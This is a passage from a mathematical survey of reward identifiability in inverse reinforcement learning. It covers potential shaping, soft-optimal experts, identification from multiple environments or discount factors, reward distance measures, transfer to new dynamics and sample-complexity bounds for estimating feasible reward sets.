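The two drivers who behaved differently on the wet road had different rewards but gave the same demonstrations. The ambiguity arose partly because apprenticeship learning uses only the expert's feature expectations. But even a learner who knew the transition law and the expert's policy in every state would be left with many candidate rewards. No amount of data can distinguish rewards that produce the same behaviour, so the size of the set of candidates limits what any theorem about reward recovery can guarantee.

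### Constants, scale and potentials

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises the return of every policy by $c/(1-\gamma)$, which leaves their ranking alone. (This holds for tasks that run forever or for a fixed number of steps. If the agent can end the task early, a bonus on every step gives it a reason to carry on.)

Multiplying the reward by a positive number also preserves the ranking, so an exactly optimal expert never reveals the scale of her reward. For a soft-optimal expert, doubling the reward has the same effect on her choices as halving the temperature $\lambda$, so only the ratio $r/\lambda$ is identifiable unless $\lambda$ is known. The results below treat $\lambda$ as known.

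Ng, Harada and Russell described a much larger ambiguity in 1999. Take any bounded function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and pay the agent $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ on top of its usual reward whenever it goes from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole trajectory the extra payments telescope:

$$\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=-\Phi(s_0).$$

Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The agent gains $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on arriving in $s'$ and loses $\Phi(s')$ one step later, and the two cancel after discounting. Only the term for the starting state remains, and no policy can influence it. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the optimal policies stay the same.

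Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that Ng, Harada and Russell let the reward depend on the next state, so their result holds under every transition law at once. An IRL method usually returns a reward $r(s,a)$ that depends only on the state and action. In such a reward, the shaping bonus becomes $\gamma\,\mathbb E[\Phi(s')\mid s,a]-\Phi(s)$. The expectation is computed under one particular transition law, so the bonus is generally a shaping term only for that law.

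### What exact optimality leaves open

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two deterministic actions. "Stay" keeps the agent where it is, and "move" takes it to the other state. The discount factor is 0.5. Staying in B gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. An exactly optimal expert moves when in A and stays when in B, so the value is 1 in A and 2 in B.

The learner can infer only two inequalities on the four unknown rewards from this policy: in A, moving is at least as good as staying, and in B, staying is at least as good as moving. The reward for moving in B could be $-100$ instead of 0 without changing the policy, and no potential changes that reward alone. So an exactly optimal expert's behaviour is consistent with all the shaped rewards and many others.

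A bonus of 1 for each action the expert takes, and 0 for any other, also always explains her policy, because following it then collects the largest possible reward at every step. Positive bonuses that differ between states may not explain it, although Cao and colleagues write that any positive numbers will do. For example, if the expert moves in A for a bonus of 100 and stays in B for a bonus of 0.01, the best policy is instead to move back and forth between the two states.

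### The rewards compatible with a soft-optimal expert

A soft-optimal expert takes every action with some probability, and the exact probabilities carry more information. Let $\pi$ be her policy, and suppose $r$ is a reward that explains it, with soft value function $V$. The softmax form gives $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, and $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,a]$. Solving for the reward,

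$$r(s,a)=V(s)+\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,a].$$

Every reward that explains $\pi$ therefore has the form

$$r_f(s,a)=f(s)+\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[f(s')\mid s,a]$$

for some function $f$ of the state. Cao and colleagues prove that the converse also holds: for any $f$ whatever, $\pi$ is soft-optimal under $r_f$. To check this, try $f$ as the value function. The Q-values are then $r_f+\gamma\,\mathbb E[f(s')]=f(s)+\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$, and the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation becomes

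$$\lambda\log\sum_a\exp\Big(\frac{f(s)+\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)}{\lambda}\Big)=f(s)+\lambda\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=f(s).$$

So $f$ solves the soft Bellman equation for $r_f$. This equation has only one bounded solution, so if $f$ is bounded, it is the value function of $r_f$, and the softmax of the corresponding Q-values is $\pi$. Cao and colleagues work with finite state spaces and prove uniqueness separately with Jensen's inequality.

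The policy thus contains no information about the value function, which is all we would still need to recover the reward. Two compatible rewards $r_f$ and $r_g$ differ by $\gamma\,\mathbb E[\Phi(s')]-\Phi(s)$ with $\Phi=g-f$, so potential shaping accounts for the whole ambiguity. A constant $f$ only shifts the reward by a constant. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ entries and the policy supplies $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves the $n$ values of $f$ free. Kang reports that econometricians had this result much earlier, when Magnac and Thesmar proved it for dynamic discrete choice models in 2002.

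### One policy and three predictions

If the expert in the two-state example is soft-optimal with $\lambda=1$, solving the soft Bellman equation gives values of 1.76 in A and 2.46 in B. She moves 59% of the time in A and stays 79% of the time in B. Shaping her reward with $\Phi(A)=0$ and $\Phi(B)=2$ produces a reward that looks quite different but gives the same policy. Setting $f=0$ in the formula produces another, $\log\pi$.

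| State and action | Expert's probability | Original reward | Shaped reward | $\log\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.41 | 0 | 0 | −0.88 |
| A, move | 0.59 | 0 | 1 | −0.53 |
| B, stay | 0.79 | 1 | 0 | −0.23 |
| B, move | 0.21 | 0 | −2 | −1.58 |

If a barrier is then added so that moving in A leads back to A, both actions in A give a reward of 0 under the original reward and have the same result, so the expert picks each with probability 0.5. Under the shaped reward, moving gives 1 more than staying, so the predicted probability of moving is $e/(1+e)\approx0.73$. The shaped reward still includes the bonus for the expected arrival in B, although the agent no longer gets there. If the learner had recorded the bonus as a function of the actual next state, the blocked move would give no more reward than staying, and the prediction would be right.

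The error can push the predicted probability of moving into the barrier arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. This probability is above 0.9999 with $\Phi(B)=20$ and below 0.0001 with $\Phi(B)=-20$, although the original behaviour is the same in both cases.

The reward $\log\pi$ predicts 0.59, the same as before the barrier went up. Its value function is zero under any transition law, so planning with it reproduces the old behaviour in every environment. Cao and colleagues argue that many maximum-entropy IRL methods tacitly assume such a reward, because they model the expert as myopic, choosing actions in proportion to $\exp(r(s,a))$ without considering later consequences.

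### Continuous states and actions

Belomestny and colleagues prove the formula for measurable state spaces with finitely many actions. They admit any $f$ with a finite mean square under the distribution of states that the expert visits in the long run, and they require the policies to agree at almost every such state. In the same mean-square norm they show that

$$\lVert f-\gamma\,\mathbb E[f(s')]\rVert\ge(1-\gamma)\lVert f\rVert.$$

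The reason is that averaging over next states cannot increase the mean square when the states follow their long-run distribution, so the second term has norm at most $\gamma\lVert f\rVert$. Different functions $f$ therefore give different rewards, and if two compatible rewards are within $\epsilon$ of each other, their value functions are within $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. (Their least-squares rule for choosing one representative also rests on this inequality.)

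Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow infinitely many actions as well. Their setting has a finite horizon $T$, no discounting, and rewards that can change from step to step, so the potentials $\psi_1,\dots,\psi_T$ can also change, with $\psi_{T+1}=0$ after the end. Two rewards produce the same distribution over trajectories if and only if their difference is

$$\psi_t(s)-\mathbb E[\psi_{t+1}(s')\mid s,a]$$

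plus a function that is zero at almost every state-action pair the expert visits. The proof takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two policies' densities. The ratio is 1 exactly when the difference in rewards cancels against the difference in values.

The "almost every" matters more in a continuous space than in a table, because any single state usually has probability zero, so changing the reward there has no effect on behaviour. The same can be true of larger regions. If the merging driver never starts on the hard shoulder and cannot reach it, her demonstrations do not constrain the reward there. Demonstrations from a driver with other priorities would not help. The entropy bonus gives every action positive density, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that all soft-optimal policies for bounded rewards in a given environment therefore assign probability zero to the same sets.

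### An action with a known reward

The formula has one unknown number per state, so knowing one reward per state should be enough to determine these numbers. Econometricians have long relied on this. According to Kang, the model in Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines includes the cost of a new engine, which does not have to be inferred from the data.

Let $a_s$ be the action whose reward is known in state $s$. The softmax form gives $V(s)=Q(s,a_s)-\lambda\log\pi(a_s\mid s)$, and substituting for $Q$ gives

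$$V(s)=r(s,a_s)-\lambda\log\pi(a_s\mid s)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,a_s].$$

Everything on the right except $V$ is known. As in the soft Bellman equation, averaging and discounting shrink the largest gap between two guesses at $V$ to at most $\gamma$ times its size. The right-hand side is therefore a contraction, and it has exactly one bounded fixed point if $\log\pi(a_s\mid s)$ is bounded. The compatible-reward formula then gives the reward of every other action. This works for continuous state spaces as well as finite ones, and an error of at most $\epsilon$ in $\log\pi(a_s\mid s)$ causes an error of at most $\lambda\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in $V$.

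In the two-state example, suppose the rewards for staying in A and moving in B are both known to be 0. The equation for A is $V(A)=0.88+0.5\,V(A)$, so $V(A)=1.76$. The equation for B is $V(B)=1.58+0.5\,V(A)$, so $V(B)=2.46$. The reward for staying in B is then $2.46-0.23-0.5\times2.46=1$, and the reward for moving in A is 0.

Kang describes the known-reward assumption as a normalisation, not a restriction, because it fits any behaviour. That is true, but it also means the learner can never detect a false assumption from the data. Suppose the learner assumes instead that the reward for staying is 0 in both states. This is wrong for B, yet the equations still have a solution, $V(A)=1.76$ and $V(B)=0.46$, and the resulting reward is exactly the shaped one in the table. The learner would reproduce the expert's behaviour but still predict 0.73 at the barrier. Predicting behaviour in a new environment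 therefore requires the assumed reward to be correct.

### Two environments or two discount factors

A different way to remove the ambiguity is to watch the same reward at work under different conditions. Behaviour in the first environment gives $r=\lambda\log\pi_1+f_1-\gamma_1P_1f_1$, where $P_1f_1$ is short for the expected next value of $f_1$ under the first transition law. Behaviour in the second gives the same expression with subscripts 2. Since both equal $r$, subtracting them yields

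$$(f_1-\gamma_1P_1f_1)-(f_2-\gamma_2P_2f_2)=\lambda\log\pi_2-\lambda\log\pi_1.$$

The right-hand side is known, so this is a linear system with $|S||A|$ equations and $2|S|$ unknowns. Some pair of constant functions always solves the homogeneous version, in which the right-hand side is zero. Cao and colleagues prove that if every solution of the homogeneous version includes at least one constant function, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the intuition that a non-constant solution is a change of reward that counts as shaping in both environments, so neither expert's policy can reveal it.

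The barrier passes this test. With it in place, both actions in A have the same result, so the expert's choosing them equally often shows directly that their rewards are equal. The shaped reward gives these actions rewards that differ by 1, so it cannot explain her behaviour in both environments.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn the condition into a rank test. They place the matrices $I-\gamma_1P_{1,a}$ and $I-\gamma_2P_{2,a}$ side by side, with one block of rows for each action. Two experts identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank $2|S|-1$. In 100 random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, as required. Two experts also identified the reward on a 100-state grid when they faced different amounts of noise in their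 movements.

Observing experts with two different discount factors can also identify the reward up to a constant, without a second environment. The comparison separates immediate reward from future value because the less patient expert gives less weight to the future. Suppose a reward change is a shaping under both discount factors, so that $f_1-\gamma_1Pf_1=f_2-\gamma_2Pf_2$ for every action. Rearranging gives $f_1-f_2=P(\gamma_1f_1-\gamma_2f_2)$. The left-hand side does not depend on the action, so $\gamma_1f_1-\gamma_2f_2$ must have the same expected next value under every action. If only constant functions have that property, then $\gamma_1f_1-\gamma_2f_2$ and $f_1-f_2$ are both constant. Since $\gamma_1\ne\gamma_2$, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are then constant, and so is the reward change.

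In practice the learner has to estimate the transition matrices, and a small error can change the rank of the stacked matrix. Rolland and colleagues show that if every estimated matrix is within $\epsilon$ of the true one, and the second-smallest singular value of the estimated stack exceeds $\epsilon\sqrt{2|A|}\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)$, then the true matrices pass the rank test.

No number of experts is enough to recover the full reward if part of the state evolves on its own, like the weather. A driver can't change the weather, so a reward for sunshine doesn't affect how she drives in any environment, and her driving can't reveal it. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any state variable whose next value depends only on its present value. Such variables are common in economics. In a model of a firm's investment with 400 states, where productivity evolves on its own, the rank was 552, below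 the 799 needed for full recovery. Full recovery may be unnecessary, though, because a reward for sunshine is harmless as long as the driver can't control the weather.

All of these results assume soft-optimal experts. Rolland and colleagues show that the results still hold if another strongly convex regulariser replaces the entropy. For exactly optimal experts, Amin and Singh proved in 2016 that a learner that can choose the environments recovers a state-only reward up to a constant and a scale factor.

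### Restricting the reward

Instead of collecting more data, a theorem can assume more about the reward. The most common restriction is that it depends only on the state. In that case the compatible-reward formula must give the same number for every action, so for any two actions $a$ and $b$,

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}=\gamma\,\big(\mathbb E[f(s')\mid s,a]-\mathbb E[f(s')\mid s,b]\big).$$

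Choice frequencies now determine differences in expected next value between actions, so they determine $f$ up to adding a function that has the same expected next value under every action. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the only such functions are constants. This is the same condition as for two discount factors.

Behaviour can contradict the assumption that the reward depends only on the state, unlike the assumption that the reward for one action is known. The expert in the two-state example has a reward that depends on her action. Her choices in A imply $f(B)-f(A)=0.70$, but her choices in B imply 2.70, so no state-only reward explains her choices in both states.

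When transitions are deterministic, the condition can be stated in terms of links between states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either one in a single step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The reward is identifiable if and only if all states are linked. This makes precise a 2018 result by Fu and colleagues, which is the basis of adversarial IRL. Kang shows that their approach to separating reward from potential needs a state-only reward, deterministic transitions, linked states and an exact solution of the training problem, and that the ambiguity can return if any one of these is missing.

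Random transitions are harder because different distributions can have the same average. Suppose that in each of three states one action leads to state 1 or state 3 with equal probability, and the other leads to state 2. The function with values 0, 1 and 2 then has an expected next value of 1 under both actions, so it is invisible in behaviour. Cao and colleagues show that this cannot happen if there are as many actions with linearly independent next-state distributions as there are possible next states. The merging driver has three actions but a continuum of possible next states, so her problem cannot meet this criterion, and one would have to check the original condition on expected next values directly.

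A fixed deadline also helps identify the reward. Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that a reward that stays the same over time is identifiable up to a constant in suitable deterministic problems with a finite horizon. Cao and colleagues extend this to random transitions and a known final reward. In the two-state example, two decisions are enough to see why this works. At the last decision there is no future to consider, so choice frequencies show how the immediate rewards in each state differ. The only new factor in the decision before it is the value of the next state, so the frequencies in A reveal the difference in value between A and B, leaving only a constant unknown.

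This only works if the agent can reach every state in the same number of steps. If the states split into groups that the agent visits in strict rotation, adding $c$ to the rewards of one group and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from those of the next doesn't change the agent's behaviour. The reward must also not vary with time. Otherwise, rewards that differ only through the time-dependent potentials of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour again produce the same behaviour.

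The later convergence theorems most often restrict rewards to a linear class, $r_\theta(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$ with $d$ features. For this class, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two parameters give the same behaviour exactly when their difference produces a shaping term, apart from state-action pairs the expert never visits. The curvature of their training objective is zero in exactly the directions that produce shaping terms. If no non-zero parameter produces a shaping term, the parameter is unique, even in a continuous space. In the two-state example, a single feature that equals 1 for staying in B and 0 elsewhere satisfies this condition, and the expert's behaviour implies $\theta=1$.

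Designers can easily violate the condition by accident because they often include features for progress, such as the reduction in distance to the end of the slip road. If such a feature has the form $\gamma\,\mathbb E[\Phi(s')]-\Phi(s)$, no demonstration can determine its weight.

Assuming that the reward is a combination of given features can also make it identifiable where adding experts cannot. For the investment model, Rolland and colleagues use sales, remaining capital and investment as the features. With two experts, the reward is then identifiable exactly, including the additive constant, because no combination of these features is constant. This requires the true reward to be a combination of the three features.

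### When two rewards are close

A convergence theorem must specify a distance as well as a target. One useful distance is the largest difference between the true and estimated rewards, $\lVert r-\hat r\rVert_\infty$. If it is at most $\epsilon$, then planning with $\hat r$ instead of $r$ lowers the return by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, whatever the transition law. The factor of 2 arises because the returns computed with $\hat r$ can be wrong by up to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ for both the best policy and the chosen one. For a linear reward with bounded features, a small error in the parameter implies a small $\lVert r-\hat r\rVert_\infty$.

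The converse fails, because the original and shaped rewards of the two-state example give the same behaviour even though they differ by 2 in one entry. An error measured in a parameter norm can therefore be large without affecting behaviour, at least in the environment where the data come from.

Some distances are designed to ignore shaping and scale. EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, works with rewards $R(s,a,s')$ that may depend on the next state. It first replaces each reward by

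$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are independent draws from fixed distributions that the user chooses. Substituting $R=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ gives zero, so the transformation removes every potential. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two transformed rewards over a chosen set of transitions and reports $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which rescaling does not affect. No transition law enters the calculation.

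STARC (standardised reward comparison), introduced by Skalse and colleagues in 2023, uses the transition law. One version replaces each reward by the advantage of a fixed reference policy, $Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$, which is the same for all shaped versions of a reward under that law. It then rescales the results to length one and measures the distance between them. Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC distances give upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss in return.

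For the original and shaped rewards above, STARC computed with the barrier-free transition law gives a distance of zero, while EPIC with uniform distributions gives a correlation of $13/21$ and a distance of 0.44. They differ because EPIC also includes transitions that do not occur in the original environment, such as moving in A and ending up in A. STARC is the appropriate measure if the environment will stay as it is. If the environment may change, a STARC distance of zero does not guarantee that the rewards will remain equivalent.

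### Transfer to new dynamics

How much harm an unresolved potential does depends on how far the transition law changes. Suppose the learner recovers $r+\gamma P\Phi-\Phi$ in an environment with law $P$ and uses it in one with law $P'$. Adding and subtracting $\gamma P'\Phi$ splits the error into a shaping term for the new environment, which is harmless, and a remainder,

$$\gamma\big(P\Phi-P'\Phi\big).$$

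If the barrier in the two-state example blocks only 1% of attempts to leave A, the remainder is 0.01 for moving in A and zero elsewhere, so the prediction is nearly right. If the barrier is complete, the remainder for moving in A is 1. The remainder also grows with the potential $\Phi$, so a small change in the dynamics is safe only if the method keeps $\Phi$ from becoming very large.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) uses principal angles to describe when experts in two environments can identify a reward. Each transition law has its own subspace of shaping terms. The first principal angle between two such subspaces is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair. The first angle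 is always zero because constant rewards belong to both subspaces. If the second is also zero, the environments share a non-constant shaping term, and the two experts cannot identify the reward.

A rank test only shows whether the second angle is zero, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the larger this angle is, the better a reward learned from two experts transfers to a new environment. Leaving constants aside, each expert in the two-state example narrows the reward down to a line. If estimation errors widen each line to a strip of half-width $\epsilon$, two strips that cross at an angle $\theta$ overlap in a diamond whose far corners are $\epsilon/\sin(\theta/2)$ from the centre. The angle between the environments with and without the barrier is about 19°, so an error of $\epsilon$ may grow about sixfold. For two experts without a barrier and with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9,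 the angle is about 15°, so the error may grow by a factor of about 7.5.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two guarantees in the 2024 paper. A large second angle between the experts' environments allows transfer to arbitrary dynamics. Local transfer is guaranteed when the largest angle between the old and new environments is small, because a shaping term in one is then nearly a shaping term in the other. A learner who wants transfer to arbitrary dynamics should therefore look for experts in very different environments, but similar environments are enough for local transfer.

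Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that explains two experts also gives the right policy in a third environment exactly when watching a third expert there would reveal nothing new about the reward. This is again a condition on ranks. In the investment model, two experts facing productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04 were enough to predict behaviour with shocks of size 0.6, even though the reward was not identifiable. In a grid with 400 states and random wind, four experts with different wind distributions were enough to predict behaviour under any other.

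The rank tests require finite matrices. Cao and colleagues say that their results largely transfer to continuous settings with essentially the same proofs. This is plausible for uniqueness, but stability can fail. Suppose random disturbances shift the driver's car by a few centimetres at every step, and let $f$ alternate between $+1$ and $-1$ with every millimetre of road. The expected next value of $f$ is then almost zero under every action, so the shaping term $f-\gamma Pf$ is almost equal to $f$ in every environment with similar disturbances. The subspaces of shaping terms for any two such environments therefore nearly meet in this direction, and finer oscillations bring them arbitrarily close. As a result, two experts may determine the reward in principle, but no bound on the reward error in terms of the policy error holds for all rewards.

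A finite set of features or a smoothness assumption excludes these oscillations. Knowing the reward for one action also solves the problem, because the resulting contraction bounds the error directly. The oscillating error is harmless in environments with similar disturbances, because no action can yield more of it than another. But it still counts in full in a theorem that measures error by the largest or mean-square difference between rewards.

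## Estimating the set of all rewards that explain the expert

A learner who has one expert, one environment and no grounds for restricting the reward can still keep every reward that explains the expert's behaviour. These rewards form the feasible set. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, treat an IRL algorithm as a rule for picking one member of this set. Every such algorithm starts from an estimate of the set, so a bound on the estimate's error is useful whichever rule is applied.

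### How estimation errors reach the set

For an exactly optimal expert, a reward is feasible if and only if it has the form

$$r(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,a]-\zeta(s,a)\,\mathbf 1\{\pi^E(a\mid s)=0\}$$

for some function $V$ of the state and some penalties $\zeta\ge0$. (The symbol $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise.) The first two terms are potential shaping. The penalty for an action the expert never takes can have any size. In the two-state example of the last section, the original reward has $V(A)=1$, $V(B)=2$ and penalties of 0.5 for staying in A and 1.5 for moving in B.

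A learner who doesn't know the transition law or the expert's policy can put estimates $\hat P$ and $\hat\pi^E$ into the same formula. With $V$ and $\zeta$ held fixed, the true and estimated rewards for a state-action pair differ by at most

$$\zeta(s,a)\,\mathbf 1\{\pi^E(a\mid s)=0,\ \hat\pi^E(a\mid s)>0\}+\gamma\,\Big|\sum_{s'}\big(P-\hat P\big)(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big|.$$

The first term comes from actions that the learner wrongly attributes to the expert. If the expert is deterministic, one query in each state removes this term. The second term shrinks as the learner samples more transitions.

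So every true reward has a near neighbour in the estimated set, and a similar argument works in the other direction. In symbols, the Hausdorff distance between the two sets is

$$\mathcal H(\mathcal R,\hat{\mathcal R})=\max\Big\{\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\inf_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal R}}d(r,\hat r),\ \sup_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal R}}\inf_{r\in\mathcal R}d(r,\hat r)\Big\},$$

where $d$ is a distance between single rewards. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two parts to recall and precision. Without the second part, a learner could output the set of all rewards and have no error.

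### Rates for finite problems

The 2021 paper assumes a generative model and a deterministic expert whom the learner can query in any state. If rewards are at most 1 in size, values are at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. By Hoeffding's inequality, $n$ samples from a state-action pair then reduce the second error term to order $1/((1-\gamma)\sqrt n)$. Planning with the estimated reward can multiply this error by another $1/(1-\gamma)$. The learner therefore needs on the order of $|S||A|/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$ samples to estimate the optimal Q-values to within $\epsilon$.

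The theorem also covers planning in a second, known environment, provided that every reward feasible in the first is also feasible in the second. This is a strong condition, and the barrier in the two-state example violates it. The rule for choosing a reward from the estimated set also matters. In Metelli and colleagues' tests on 200 random problems, choosing at random improved with more data, but more slowly than maximum-entropy IRL or choosing the reward that maximises the gap between the expert's action and the others.

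AceIRL, an algorithm by Lindner and colleagues, does not use a generative model. It has to reach a state before it can sample there, so it repeatedly computes a policy that visits the state-action pairs with the most uncertain estimates. In the worst case it needs on the order of $H^5|S||A|/\epsilon^2$ samples for horizon $H$, the same as uniform sampling with a generative model.

Both rates are linear in $|S|$ because the proofs control the error for one $V$ at a time. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the Hausdorff distance, which requires closeness for all rewards at once. The worst $V$ takes its largest value wherever $\hat P$ is too high and its smallest wherever $\hat P$ is too low. The error is then proportional to $\lVert P-\hat P\rVert_1$, which is of order $\sqrt{|S|/n}$, so each state-action pair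 needs about $|S|$ times as many samples.

They also prove that no algorithm can avoid this factor. Suppose rewards lie between $-1$ and 1 and may change from step to step, and let $d$ be the largest difference in any entry. Then for some problem of the given size, any algorithm that achieves a Hausdorff distance of at most $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ needs on average at least

$$\frac{1}{1024}\,\frac{H^3|S||A|}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\frac12\log\frac1\delta+\frac{|S|}{5}\Big)$$

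samples, even if it knows the expert's policy. In the hard problems behind the $|S|$ term, each action raises the probability of some next states slightly and lowers that of others. The number of possible patterns is exponential in $|S|$, and the learner has to find the right one for each action.

For the merging driver, dividing each of the four numbers into only ten intervals gives 10,000 states. With three actions, 20 steps, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the lower bound is about 47 billion samples. With a hundred intervals per number, it is about $5\times10^{18}$. These bounds are for the worst case, and a real road may be much easier. The guarantee for uniform sampling grows at the same rate as the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, but the constants differ. For the 10,000-state problem, it requires $1.5\times10^{16}$ samples, about 320,000 times the lower bound.

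Restricting the form of the reward can make the feasible set sensitive to small estimation errors. Suppose the expert's action leads to state $+$ with probability 0.501 and to state $-$ otherwise, while the alternative leads to each with probability 0.5. If the reward depends only on the state, the feasible rewards are those with $r(+)\ge r(-)$. Estimating the probability 0.501 as 0.499 reverses this inequality, and the reward with $r(+)=1$ and $r(-)=-1$ is then at distance 1 from the nearest reward in the estimated set. If the reward may also depend on the action, adding a bonus of 0.002 for the expert's action makes this reward feasible under the estimate. Metelli and colleagues give similar examples for rewards that stay the same over time and for rewards that must favour the expert's action by a fixed margin. State-only rewards help with identifiability, as the last section explained,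 but they rule out a uniform error bound of this kind.

### Is the inverse problem harder?

The 2021 paper closed with the question of whether IRL is intrinsically harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023) answer that it is not much harder "in a certain sense". They study learning from a fixed dataset, which may not cover every state, and learning by exploring in episodes. In both cases they compare true and estimated rewards that have the same $V$ and $\zeta$, averaging the difference in value over the states that a policy visits. This pairing makes their criterion at least as strict as the Hausdorff distance for the same $d$. They also construct problems in which Lindner and colleagues' measure gives an error of 0 and Zhao, Wang and Bai's gives 1.

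Their estimate subtracts an allowance for uncertainty, so that with high probability $\hat r\le r$ everywhere. If $\pi^*$ is optimal for $r$ and $\hat\pi$ is optimal for $\hat r$, then

$$J(\hat\pi;r)\ \ge\ J(\hat\pi;\hat r)\ \ge\ J(\pi^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ J(\pi^*;r)-\epsilon.$$

The first step uses $\hat r\le r$, the second uses the optimality of $\hat\pi$, and the third uses the closeness of the two rewards along $\pi^*$. Planning with $\hat r$ is therefore safe if $r$ is the expert's reward. But the $V$ and $\zeta$ for that reward are unknown, so the learner can't determine which member of the estimated set to plan with.

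The table leaves out constants and logarithms, with the largest reward set to 1. The coverage coefficient $C^\star$ is large if the logged data rarely contains the pairs that the evaluated policy visits.

| Result | Access to the environment | What has to be close | Samples or episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metelli and colleagues, 2021 | Generative model | Optimal Q-values, one chosen reward from each set | $\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$ |
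| Lindner and colleagues | Episodes | Performance from the initial state | $H^5\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert/\epsilon^2$ |
| Metelli and colleagues, 2023 | Generative model | Every entry of every reward | $H^3\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert/\epsilon^2$ |
| Zhao and colleagues, offline | Fixed log | Values along one policy, all rewards | $H^4\lvert S\rvert^2C^\star/\epsilon^2$ |
| Zhao and colleagues, online | Episodes | Values along every policy, all rewards | $H^4\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert/\epsilon^2$ |

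The offline rate resembles that of ordinary offline reinforcement learning apart from one factor of $|S|$, and in this sense the inverse problem is not much harder. The online theorem applies only when $\epsilon$ is at most $H^{-9}(|S||A|)^{-6}$. With 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, this limit is $8\times10^{-15}$.

### Linear MDPs do not rescue the feasible set

All of these rates are infinite in a continuous space. In ordinary reinforcement learning, one of the first models to try in that case is the linear MDP. It has a known map $\phi(s,a)$ to $d$ features, and at each step $h$ the transition law and the reward are both linear in these features:

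$$p_h(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot\mu_h(s'),\qquad r_h(s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot\theta_h.$$

The measures $\mu_h$ and the weights $\theta_h$ are unknown. If the features are nonnegative and sum to one, the next state follows a mixture of $d$ fixed distributions with weights $\phi(s,a)$. The expected value of any function $V$ at the next state is $\phi(s,a)\cdot\int V\,d\mu_h$, so every Q-function is linear in $\phi$. The learner can therefore represent a Q-function with $d$ numbers per step, however many states there are.

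Lazzati and colleagues prove that this structure is not enough to estimate the feasible set efficiently. Even if the expert is deterministic and the learner can query her in any state, the number of queries must grow at least linearly in $|S|$.

A one-step task shows how this can happen. It starts in one of $|S|$ states with equal probability, and in every state the two actions have features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so their rewards are $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. If the expert always takes the first action, the feasible set is $\theta_1\ge\theta_2$. If she takes the second action in a single state, the set collapses to $\theta_1=\theta_2$. The reward $(1,-1)$ belongs to the first set and is at distance 1 from the second. To tell these two experts apart, the learner has to find the exceptional state, and $n$ queries find it with probability at most $n/|S|$. The features describe the environment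 and the reward, but they don't connect the expert's choice in one state with her choice in another. (The second expert has to be indifferent between the actions, which the definition of feasibility allows.)

The difficulty lies in learning the expert's policy, not the environment. If the learner knows that policy everywhere, an algorithm by Lazzati and colleagues estimates the feasible set from about $H^5d^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes, regardless of $|S|$. But demonstrations can never reveal the policy everywhere in a continuous space. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) extends the negative result to suboptimal experts and to some other kinds of function approximation.

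### Reward compatibility

In the one-step task, the expert's single exception costs her very little under the reward $(1,-1)$. She earns $1-2/|S|$ on average when the best possible is 1. The 2024 paper turns this shortfall into a new target, the (non)compatibility of a reward with the expert:

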